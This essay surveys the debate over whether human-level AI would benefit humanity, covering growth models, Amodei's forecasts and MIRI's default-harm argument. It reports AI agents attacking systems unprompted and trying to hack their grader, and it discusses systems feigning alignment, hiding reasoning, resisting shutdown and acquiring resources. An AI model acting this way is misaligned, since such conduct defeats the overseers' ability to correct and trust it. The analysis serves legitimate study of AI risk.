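# Would a new human-level intelligence benefit humanity, and can we know before creating it?

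## The question and the terms it uses

Whether a new human-level intelligence would benefit humanity is a question in philosophy and in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The question is whether we should expect a nonhuman mind as able as ours to make us better off, and how we could tell before it exists. Several companies are trying to build such a mind in software, and they justify this by the benefits they expect it to bring.

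A mind of this sort is a novel intelligence, meaning it is neither human nor descended from humans, so human experience is an uncertain guide to it. Parents cannot know how a child will turn out either, but they know a lot about children in general, such as how long one is likely to live and roughly how much harm a single person can do. We have much less of this background knowledge about a novel intelligence, though how much less is disputed.

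### Four things to find out in advance

A small example is a laboratory that proposes to build a system for designing medicines. Given a disease, the system would work out which molecules might treat it, plan the experiments and learn from the results. AI developers say they want something close to this. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit attached to the AI company OpenAI, lists better treatments and cures among its three priority programmes.

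Anyone judging the medicine designer before it existed would first have to ask what it can do. That is probably easy to answer for a narrow tool, but harder for a system that understands human biochemistry well enough to cure people, because the same knowledge could be used to poison them. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's statement of its aims, Sam Altman (2026) concedes that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen.

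The system's aim is a separate matter. Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what the people it affects want or would endorse. Suppose the developers train the system to propose drugs that pass clinical trials. Passing a trial and making patients well usually go together, but a drug can improve the blood marker that a short trial measures without affecting the disease. A system that aims at passing trials would propose such drugs and succeed by its own measure. Chemists notice the mismatch and reject the bad candidates when the system is weak, but they may not notice when it understands drugs better than they do.

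Whether the system benefits humanity also depends on who controls it. A company might use it to treat baldness because that is profitable, a health ministry might use it to fight malaria, and an army might use it to develop nerve agents. The same system could serve any of them, and a perfectly obedient one would do whatever each of them asked.

Finally, people and institutions respond to the new intelligence in ways that inspecting the mind itself would not reveal. Regulators take years over trials, or come under pressure to shorten them. Rivals build their own systems with less care. Perhaps young people stop training as chemists, and twenty years later nobody can check the system's work.

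A good result on one of these counts does not make up for a bad one on another. A brilliant, well-aligned drug designer does no good if its drugs never reach patients, and a badly aligned one does more damage the more capable it is. Evidence that a new intelligence would be very clever is therefore little help in judging whether it would be good to have.

### What kind of benefit, and to whom

The word "value" is also ambiguous. David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, an evolutionary critique of the assumption that general intelligence is good to have, distinguishes survival value (helping a species persist) from instrumental value (usefulness as a means to various ends) and moral value (worth independent of consequences). The medicine designer has instrumental value if it produces cures. Its survival value depends on other facts, since a cure for arthritis would do great good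 but hardly change how long humanity lasts, while one escaped pathogen might shorten that time. Moral value concerns the designer itself. If it is conscious, its own existence can go well or badly, and that matters whether or not it ever cures anybody.

People confuse one kind of value with another without noticing. For example, they see that intelligence gave humans control of most of the planet, which shows its instrumental value, and conclude that it is good for any species that has it. Klotz replies that *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, too short a record to support that conclusion, and calls the value of general intelligence an open empirical question. Klotz adds that work on alignment takes for granted an answer to the earlier question of whether to build such a mind at all. Both points seem right, though survival is a weak standard of benefit, since horseshoe crabs have lasted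 450 million years and few people would want to live as one.

"Humanity" is ambiguous too, since it can mean the people alive now or humanity over time, and their interests can conflict. The laboratory might have to choose between launching its medicine designer today and spending ten years checking it, which would cut the risk of a fatal catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The delay would probably mean death for a seventy-year-old woman with cancer, and the lower risk would do little to make up for that. But for a humanity that might last thousands of centuries, the lower risk is easily worth a ten-year delay. What philosophers call a person-affecting view, in the sense used here, counts only what happens to people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who might come to exist. Which view should govern is a separate dispute.

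### Expected and counterfactual benefit

Most arguments on the subject weigh good outcomes against bad ones, and the usual tool is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the medicine designer has a 70% chance of yielding a treatment that saves 200,000 lives, a 25% chance of yielding nothing, and a 5% chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. Then the expected value, in lives, is

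0.70 × 200,000 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 90,000.

If ten percentage points of probability move from "nothing" to "accident", the same calculation gives a loss of 10,000. Two people's guesses about a machine that nobody has built could easily differ by that much.

Even the figure of 90,000 overstates the case for building the designer, because it compares the designer with no medicine at all. Counterfactual benefit is the good an option does beyond what the best available alternative would have done. If chemists with ordinary software would have saved 60,000 lives anyway, at no risk of an accident, the designer adds only 30,000. If they would have saved 100,000, building the designer leaves the world 10,000 lives worse off, even though its expected value taken alone is positive.

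Both sums also need a complete list of the possible outcomes. Pharmacologists can more or less write that list for a new drug, but perhaps nobody can write it for a novel intelligence.

### Why "human-level" does not stay put

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. These are working definitions, and AI developers and researchers define AGI in different ways. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead require "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they deliberately leave specialised economic know-how out of their test. So the medicine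 designer's professional knowledge would count towards OpenAI's standard but hardly at all towards theirs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as walking, and that human cognition is not really general.

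"Human-level" is hard to define partly because people differ in education, culture and the tools they can use, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to count or how to combine the results. For these reasons, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that the term has no well-defined reference point. Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran into this problem when they surveyed AI experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They replaced the term with "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

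Machines also develop unevenly. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten mental abilities at up to 10% each. They gave GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, zero for storing new long-term memories, and a total of 57% across all ten abilities. Those scores are out of date, but the unevenness matters because the first system to reach human level at everything will probably be far above it at many things. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, but a system's mathematics can keep improving while its memory catches up.

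The most basic reason is that the new mind is software. A human chemist takes some twenty-five years to raise and train, and nobody can copy her. If a program did her work equally well, a firm with enough hardware could run ten thousand copies at five times her speed and get fifty thousand chemist-years of work every year. Each copy would be human-level, but together they would be unlike any group of humans. The firm could also improve the program and replace every copy overnight. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told George Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" (*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, September 2026). In Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and a 75% chance within thirty.

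In practice, therefore, a question about "human-level" intelligence concerns a machine that is passing beyond that level. An assessment that covered only the point when it reaches human level, when one machine designs medicines at the pace of one chemist, would miss most of its possible effects.

### Where the question comes from

The modern form of the question goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good used "ultraintelligent" to mean far beyond any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and so it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Some quotations stop there, including the one in History of Information's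 *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes the rest of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Half a century later, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, that success in creating AI could be "the biggest event in human history". They warned that it might also be the last unless people learned how to avoid the risks. The possible benefits they listed included an end to war, disease and poverty. They thought the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can. Two years later, opening a research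 centre in Cambridge, Hawking (2016) said in *LCFI Launch* that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that "we do not yet know which".

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people replied. On average, they gave a 52% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity would be good or extremely good, and a 31% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad, including 18% for "existential catastrophe". The 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors were more hopeful, at 60% good and 21% bad. Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 41% good and 35% bad. These figures are hard to interpret because each respondent had to combine capability, aims, use and the world's response into a single guess, so two people who both answered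 "30% bad" may have feared quite different things.

In December 2015 a group of researchers and investors founded OpenAI to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free from any need to make money. OpenAI (2015) called it hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly. The company has since restructured as a for-profit business, and Catherina Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it removed the safety language from its mission statement when it did so. Its mission is now to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Altman still writes that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", and he expects the behaviour of AI systems to become harder to predict as they advance.

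### Where AI stands in December 2026

People disagree about whether human-level intelligence already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that come without instructions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. Two months later AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis,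 a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported several other major results within the same ten days. Human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results.

### Five positions

Thinkers who take the question seriously hold five broad positions. The most hopeful think humanity is shorter of intelligence than of anything else, so a capable new mind would help greatly, starting with medicine. Others think such a mind would do harm by default, because nobody yet knows how to make sure of a powerful system's aims, and a mistake about them becomes more serious as the system becomes more powerful. A third group thinks nobody can know the value of such a mind beforehand, since creating it may bring outcomes that no one has thought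 of and may change what people care about. A fourth thinks benefit depends more on institutions than on intelligence, and so looks first at who owns the medicine designer, who regulates it and who can afford its drugs. A fifth proposes getting the medicines from AI that people keep as a tool, with no aims of its own, instead of from an independent mind.

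## The case that a new intelligence would help humanity greatly

People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, but a large share of their children died young. Most of the improvement since then comes from knowledge. People worked out how to breed better wheat and that germs cause disease, and their descendants eat better and live longer. Optimists argue that since knowledge comes from minds working on problems, more minds, or better ones, should produce more of it, and that a machine able to do a scientist's work is a way of getting more minds.

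Knowledge is also unusually easy to share. Only one patient can swallow a given pill, but every factory in the world can use its formula at the same time. Economists therefore call ideas nonrival. A formula costs the same to discover whether a thousand people use it or eight billion, and when the number of researchers doubles, everyone can use all the extra ideas.

There is some long-run evidence that more minds bring faster progress. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth of population and the economy has accelerated over the last million years, with a growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people alive at the time (recounted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). We would expect that pattern if each person has a small chance of discovering something useful that everyone else can copy. But larger populations also traded more and lived closer together, so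 the correlation does not show that the number of minds alone caused the faster growth.

The pattern broke down in the twentieth century because people who grew richer started having fewer children, so the wealth that new ideas produced no longer led to more thinkers. Machine minds could restore that link, because a firm can spend its profits on computers to run more researchers, and it can copy a trained program in minutes. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, concludes that standard models of research and growth generally predict explosive growth once firms can increase the supply of labour by reinvesting their output.

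### What more researchers add

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, proposed a model of this process in 1995 that much of the later work uses. In Ord's notation, knowledge grows each year by δ·L^λ·A^(1−β). Dividing by A gives its proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, L is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers), and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero because people find the easy ideas first. The larger β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find.

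Suppose that λ = 1 and β = 3, and that a country permanently doubles its research effort. Knowledge at first grows twice as fast as it would have otherwise. But the researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and the extra difficulty eventually cancels out the extra effort. In the long run, the level of knowledge is higher by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, and its growth rate is the same as it would have been without the doubling. Doubling the level of knowledge would take eight times as many researchers.

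In the model, a single batch of new minds brings only a one-time gain, but knowledge keeps growing if the number of researchers does. If research effort grows by 3% a year, knowledge eventually grows by about 1% a year, doubling roughly every seventy years. If the number of AI researchers doubles every year, knowledge grows by 26% a year and doubles every three years. Unlike a human population, a population of programs can double every year for as long as somebody keeps building the hardware or making the programs cheaper to run.

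However, the model treats research as one activity, while real research has many steps, and machines speed up some more than others. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, which has stayed near 2% a year in the United States for 150 years. But he expects "weak links" to delay the gains. For example, a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

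Jones and Tonetti (2026) model both forces together. Automated research produces more ideas and so more automation, while the tasks that machines cannot yet do slow growth. In all three of their scenarios, including the one in which machines eventually take over every task, explosive growth takes decades, much longer than most AI developers expect. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a survey of this research, describes another model in which runaway growth can occur despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

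Part of the same work supports the optimists' case. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity growth here means the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. So most of the gain came from giving machines new kinds of work, and a machine that could learn any kind of work would be an extreme case of this progress.

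### Machines that design better machines

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good (1962) described a more dramatic version of the argument, in which the machines improve as well as multiply. In his scenario, engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they build one with that of a baby, and for a little more they reach "the baby Newton". They educate this machine, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

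Good expected science to advance far faster than ever before at this point. He thought medicine would leap ahead every month, and that machines might take over the leading role from human scientists. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and thought it would be well worth it. He also expected the end of disease to cause overpopulation and efficient robots to cause unemployment, so the machines would need to give useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused.

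In his better-known 1965 paper, Good turned the story into the argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and so on. He believed that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That is too strong. Each machine is a better designer than the one before, but it also faces a harder problem, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements. Jones's equation can express this. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given computer can do, and suppose that AI does all the research. Then research effort L equals C·A, where C is the amount of computing hardware, and substituting this into the equation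 gives

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Whether progress speeds up as the software improves depends on whether λ is larger than β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, as before, the last exponent is −2, so progress slows down unless somebody keeps adding hardware. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is +0.5, so progress speeds up. If the first doubling of efficiency then takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months, the third takes six, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into less than three and a half years.

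The speeding up is worth taking seriously even if progress never becomes infinite. But Ord shows that it is harder to get than these equations suggest, because developers need time to train and test each new system before it can help build the next. Runaway growth is impossible unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and Ord thinks a burst of very fast progress would probably end when nobody could shorten it any further. He also points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour from minds of the same ability and leaves out any gain in intelligence, though more labour may be enough for the optimists' purposes.

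### Amodei's forecast

The most detailed account of what these minds might do for people is *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), by Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. He made his forecast before the technology existed, and it is specific enough that events could prove it wrong. He assumed "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, controls laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what it could achieve in its first five to ten years.

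He rejected the idea that such a country would solve everything within days. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when a firm is short of machines, and Amodei wanted to ask in the same way how much extra intelligence adds when something else is scarce. He listed five things that limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
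- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an aligned AI would not break the law or hurt anyone to get round them.
- **The laws of physics.**

Some of these limits loosen with time. A clever researcher who cannot speed up a mouse experiment may learn the same thing from cells in a dish. So Amodei expected the other limits to hold a new intelligence back at first, but expected it to gradually find ways around most of them.

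His estimate for biology rests on the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of cleverness limits these discoveries: the same few people often make more than one, many came from small, unfashionable projects, and some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, it would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to work first time.

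This argument is reasonable, but it relies on examples of success. The value of CRISPR looks obvious now, but thousands of other curiosities known in the 1980s have led nowhere. Scientists who make several major discoveries may also have better laboratories than their rivals. The factor of ten is an informed guess, as Amodei acknowledges.

The forecasts themselves vary a great deal in confidence:

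| Area | Amodei's forecast for 5–10 years after powerful AI | His reservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Eradication everywhere depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
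| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities may be harder |
| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years | Needs reliable measures of ageing, so that trials need not last decades |
| Developing countries | Economic growth of 20% a year | A "dream scenario", not what happens by default |
| Peace and democracy | No built-in tendency to advance either | A good outcome is "perhaps not even likely" |

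The cancer forecast requires AI to do more than compress a century of the current trend into a decade. Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. But his case does not depend on every forecast in the table coming true, because any one of the first four would be among the best things that ever happened to humanity.

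The AI laboratory Google DeepMind hopes for similar benefits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), its plan for avoiding severe harm, begins from the premise that AGI "promises transformative benefits". The company's announcement of the plan named some: help with drug discovery, economic growth and climate change, faster and more accurate medical diagnosis, teaching suited to each pupil, and tools that would let small organisations tackle problems that only large ones can afford to take on now.

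Diagnosis and teaching depend on existing expertise rather than new ideas, and that expertise is scarce because a good doctor can see only one patient at a time. Cheap copies of a competent machine doctor would help people in a district with no doctor, even if the machine never discovered anything. This benefit is less exciting than a cure for cancer, but the argument for it is probably safer because it doesn't require any of the growth models to be right.

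### What Amodei has said since

Both companies make money from AI, which is a reason for some caution about their hopes. Amodei raised this himself in 2024, writing that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI's benefits. He has kept the forecast in his later essays but added conditions.

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word and said it might be only one or two years away. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he discussed drug approval. A drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years passing through the American or European system, and he wrote that without reform AI would "jam or overload" it. His original forecast allowed about a year for each drug, on the grounds that treatments that work very well get through faster. COVID vaccines took nine months. If each drug instead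 takes seven or eight years, a ten-year window leaves time for one round of treatments and no chance to learn from it. Amodei wants agencies to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and early trials once the simulations work.

By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he had also decided that developers must slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, the process Good described. A group of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that a more capable group with the same aims could do catastrophic damage.

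### Whether the new minds would work for us

That incident matters because the whole optimistic case assumes that the new minds will work for us. In Jones's equation, L counts researchers working on problems that people want solved. Human researchers mostly do so because they need wages and customers and catch the same diseases as everyone else. A machine may have none of these reasons. Its discoveries would be nonrival like any others, but people don't benefit from a formula that its discoverer conceals or uses against them. The historical record shows that human intelligence has been good for humans, but a mind with other aims could use the same abilities differently.

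Good knew he was assuming this. He wrote in 1962 that the machines would need to be "properly 'motivated'". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, traces Good's concern with giving machines human-friendly goals back to 1959. His safeguard was to eventually have a single machine under United Nations control.

Today's optimists reply that developers make these minds and can examine them, correct them and decline to release them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says the risks can be very small if developers make the right choices.

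Those choices begin with training, where Shah and colleagues propose using AI systems to help people judge another system's work. People could then reward good behaviour even on tasks too hard to check unaided. In case training fails, they would also monitor the finished system and limit its access, as a bank might do with an employee it suspects of fraud. They rely on progress being fairly continuous, so that developers can find the flaws in each method before using it on a much stronger system.

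Amodei also proposes using competition and law to make AI development safer. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He proposes a law modeled on aviation regulation, under which outside experts would test the most powerful systems and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.

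All this answers the claim that disaster is a matter of luck, but it does not show that the safeguards will work. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint seems fair for the opening of Amodei's essay, though his proposals for testing and oversight are at least the kind of thing that could support his claim.

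A harder problem is that the faster AI improves, the less time people have to find out what is wrong with it. The optimists expect enormous benefits because AI can speed up its own improvement. Shah and colleagues accept this problem. They say that supervision gets harder as a system becomes more capable relative to its supervisors, and that AI might have to take on more of the safety work itself during runaway progress, but this would help only if people could trust the AI doing that work.

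Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it, because he thinks a pause is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But people who would have been cured will die because of the delay, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued. For now the delays are short. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He evidently does not expect competing companies to adopt the longer wait on their own.

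## The case that a new intelligence would harm humanity by default

The optimistic case assumes that the new minds would work on problems that people want solved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think this is false for any superintelligence that companies could build with today's methods. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that building one would kill everyone. *The Problem*, MIRI's shorter statement of the case from the same year, reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon.

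"By default" means if companies carry on roughly as they are. MIRI expects that safe ways to build a superintelligence exist, but that finding them could take several generations of researchers.

The argument has four steps. An AI system can be extremely capable and have almost any goal. Training shapes how a system behaves but does not directly specify its goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve once the system is switched off. A system that has become far more intelligent than humans does not need to bargain with us.

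### Whether a cleverer mind would be a kinder one

*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and then do it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "different minds really can just steer to different destinations," and give the example of aliens who care about having a prime number of stones in their nests. If one of these aliens became more intelligent, it would get better at arranging stones, but it would not conclude that the stones had never mattered, because caring about them was not a mistake that more intelligence could correct.

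Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis, and it is more modest than it sounds. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines it as the claim that, for any given aim, at least one possible agent has that aim. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* fully accepts this but denies that realistic training and competition would be likely to produce arbitrary aims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for arguing that a clever, hostile AI is possible and then proceeding as if they had shown it to be likely.

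Yudkowsky and Soares do not make that argument, which would be a bad one. They write that the thesis has no bearing on how easy it is to create an AI with one aim or another. On that question they rely on their account of training. Their case depends mostly on this account, which is also the part that informed critics dispute most.

### What training puts into a mind

Developers don't write a modern AI system line by line. They start with a huge network of adjustable numbers and run an algorithm that repeatedly changes the numbers so that the system's behaviour scores better. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the method, compares designing the algorithm to "designing the principle of evolution". The resulting system works, but its developers cannot tell why it behaves as it does by looking at the numbers.

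Suppose a company trains the medicine designer by rewarding it for drugs that pass trials. A system whose goal was to cure patients would score well, but so would one whose goal was to pass trials, to please whoever does the scoring, or to achieve something odd that has no human name but happened to go with high scores. As long as these systems all behave in the same way, they get the same scores, so the scores don't lead training to favour the one that aims to cure patients. MIRI expects training to produce some unpredictable stand-in for the intended goal, because training tends to find the simplest thing that works and then build on it.

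The main evidence for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them desires such as a taste for sugar and fat, not a wish to leave as many descendants as possible. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. In the same way, an AI system's stand-in aim might match the intended one throughout training and diverge from it once the system had new options.

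Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that evolution is a poor comparison. Natural selection could not have given our ancestors the goal of genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. But language models learn from human text, so they must understand "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks that having the concept so early makes honesty more likely to become one of its motives. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* provides some experimental support. It describes work in which training models on accounts of well-behaved AI greatly reduced their misbehaviour, and the effect persisted through later training.

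Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training AIs on human text helps, but *If AIs are trained on human data*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the gain to asking monkeys with typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds enormously but leaves them hopeless. They also think that some concern for humans would not be enough. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the same supplement, calls caring about us in the right way "a narrow target". For example, a system that cared only about human approval might prefer people it had made easier to please.

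Yudkowsky and Soares's monkey example is vivid, but it assumes the answer to the question in dispute, which is how much human text improves the odds. In their example, no plausible improvement would matter. Carlsmith's side has at least a mechanism and some evidence, though the evidence is about behaviour, and both sides agree that behaviour can look good for the wrong reasons.

Other experiments support MIRI's more general point that training has effects nobody chose. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes one by the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model that preferred owls produced strings of apparently meaningless numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers associated with owls. This preference is harmless, but a developer inspecting the data would have had no reason to expect it.

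### Why indifference would be enough

MIRI argues that developers will want systems that pursue their aims persistently, because nobody would pay for one that didn't. This matters because a system with odd aims might be harmless if it did little to pursue them. A system for designing medicines would be no use if it gave up when an experiment failed, so developers want one that finds another way. MIRI compares this with Stockfish, a chess program that never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plans whenever they are blocked. Stockfish presumably has no feelings about winning and only has to choose moves that lead to a win.

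In the wider world, people may also interfere with the system by switching it off before it finishes its work or by trying to give it a new aim, which is just as bad from the standpoint of the old one. Money, computers and energy are useful for almost anything. A persistent system would therefore have reasons to resist correction and acquire resources whatever its ultimate aim, even without any hatred of people or instinct for survival. MIRI compares our position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. If the system's machines copied themselves fast enough, their waste heat alone might make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

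This argument is strongest for goals with no end point, such as producing as much of something as possible. A system whose only goal was to develop one drug and then stop would gain much less from taking over the world, although it would still have some reason to avoid being interrupted.

MIRI argues that the benefits of trade would keep a superintelligence from attacking us only while it had less to gain by force. It expects the gap in strength to be very wide, and asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do and so do two centuries of work in a week. Amodei's "country of geniuses" is similar but thinks more slowly. Like Amodei, MIRI accepts that having to run experiments would slow such a nation down, but it expects the nation to get by on few of them, as the designers of space probes do.

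### Whether people could correct it in time

If progress is as continuous as Shah and colleagues expect, developers will have years to study and correct the aims of weaker systems before they build a superintelligence, so they do not have to get it right at the first attempt. A commenter on *The Problem* at the forum LessWrong estimated that three years with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

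MIRI thinks this misses the difference between a system that could take over and one that could not. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching doesn't show whether they would abuse great power. A system that wanted to keep its aims would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Training could make matters worse, since penalising suspicious reasoning may only teach the system to hide it. Current methods also depend on human judgement, which stops being reliable at some point. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Ten months later, it disbanded the team it had set up to solve the problem.

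The board-game argument is a good one, but it has the awkward implication that good behaviour is hardly evidence of safety, since the system may be pretending, while bad behaviour is still evidence of danger. MIRI says a theory that predicts from a system's behaviour in training how it will behave once it has real power would, in principle, change its mind, but it thinks the field is nowhere near having one. Critics can fairly point out that real systems have not hidden their faults very well so far. The OpenAI agents that attacked computers in 2026 did so while they were too weak to do much damage. But MIRI expects early systems to be clumsy at hiding their faults, and warns against taking comfort from it.

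Someone who accepts that ability and aims can vary independently needs all three of the other steps to hold. To reach 90% from this argument alone, they must be about 97% sure of each step, given the steps before it. Someone who gave even odds to the claim about training and 90% to each of the other two would get 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40%, which is a strong disagreement with MIRI but still a reason to be very worried.

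Most of the field seems closer to that position. In his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused. This difference affects which policies people support. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI development and then halt progress towards superintelligence. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* strongly supports the off switch, but calls a halt expensive and risky and puts more hope in strategies that don't require one.

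### What Soares thinks a good outcome would be worth

Soares makes this case despite having a high opinion of what AI could do. In a 2022 essay, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he wrote that permanently giving up superintelligence would probably make the future orders of magnitude worse. He also does not want to fix present human values in place. He hopes people will one day befriend conscious machines and have children whose values would baffle him.

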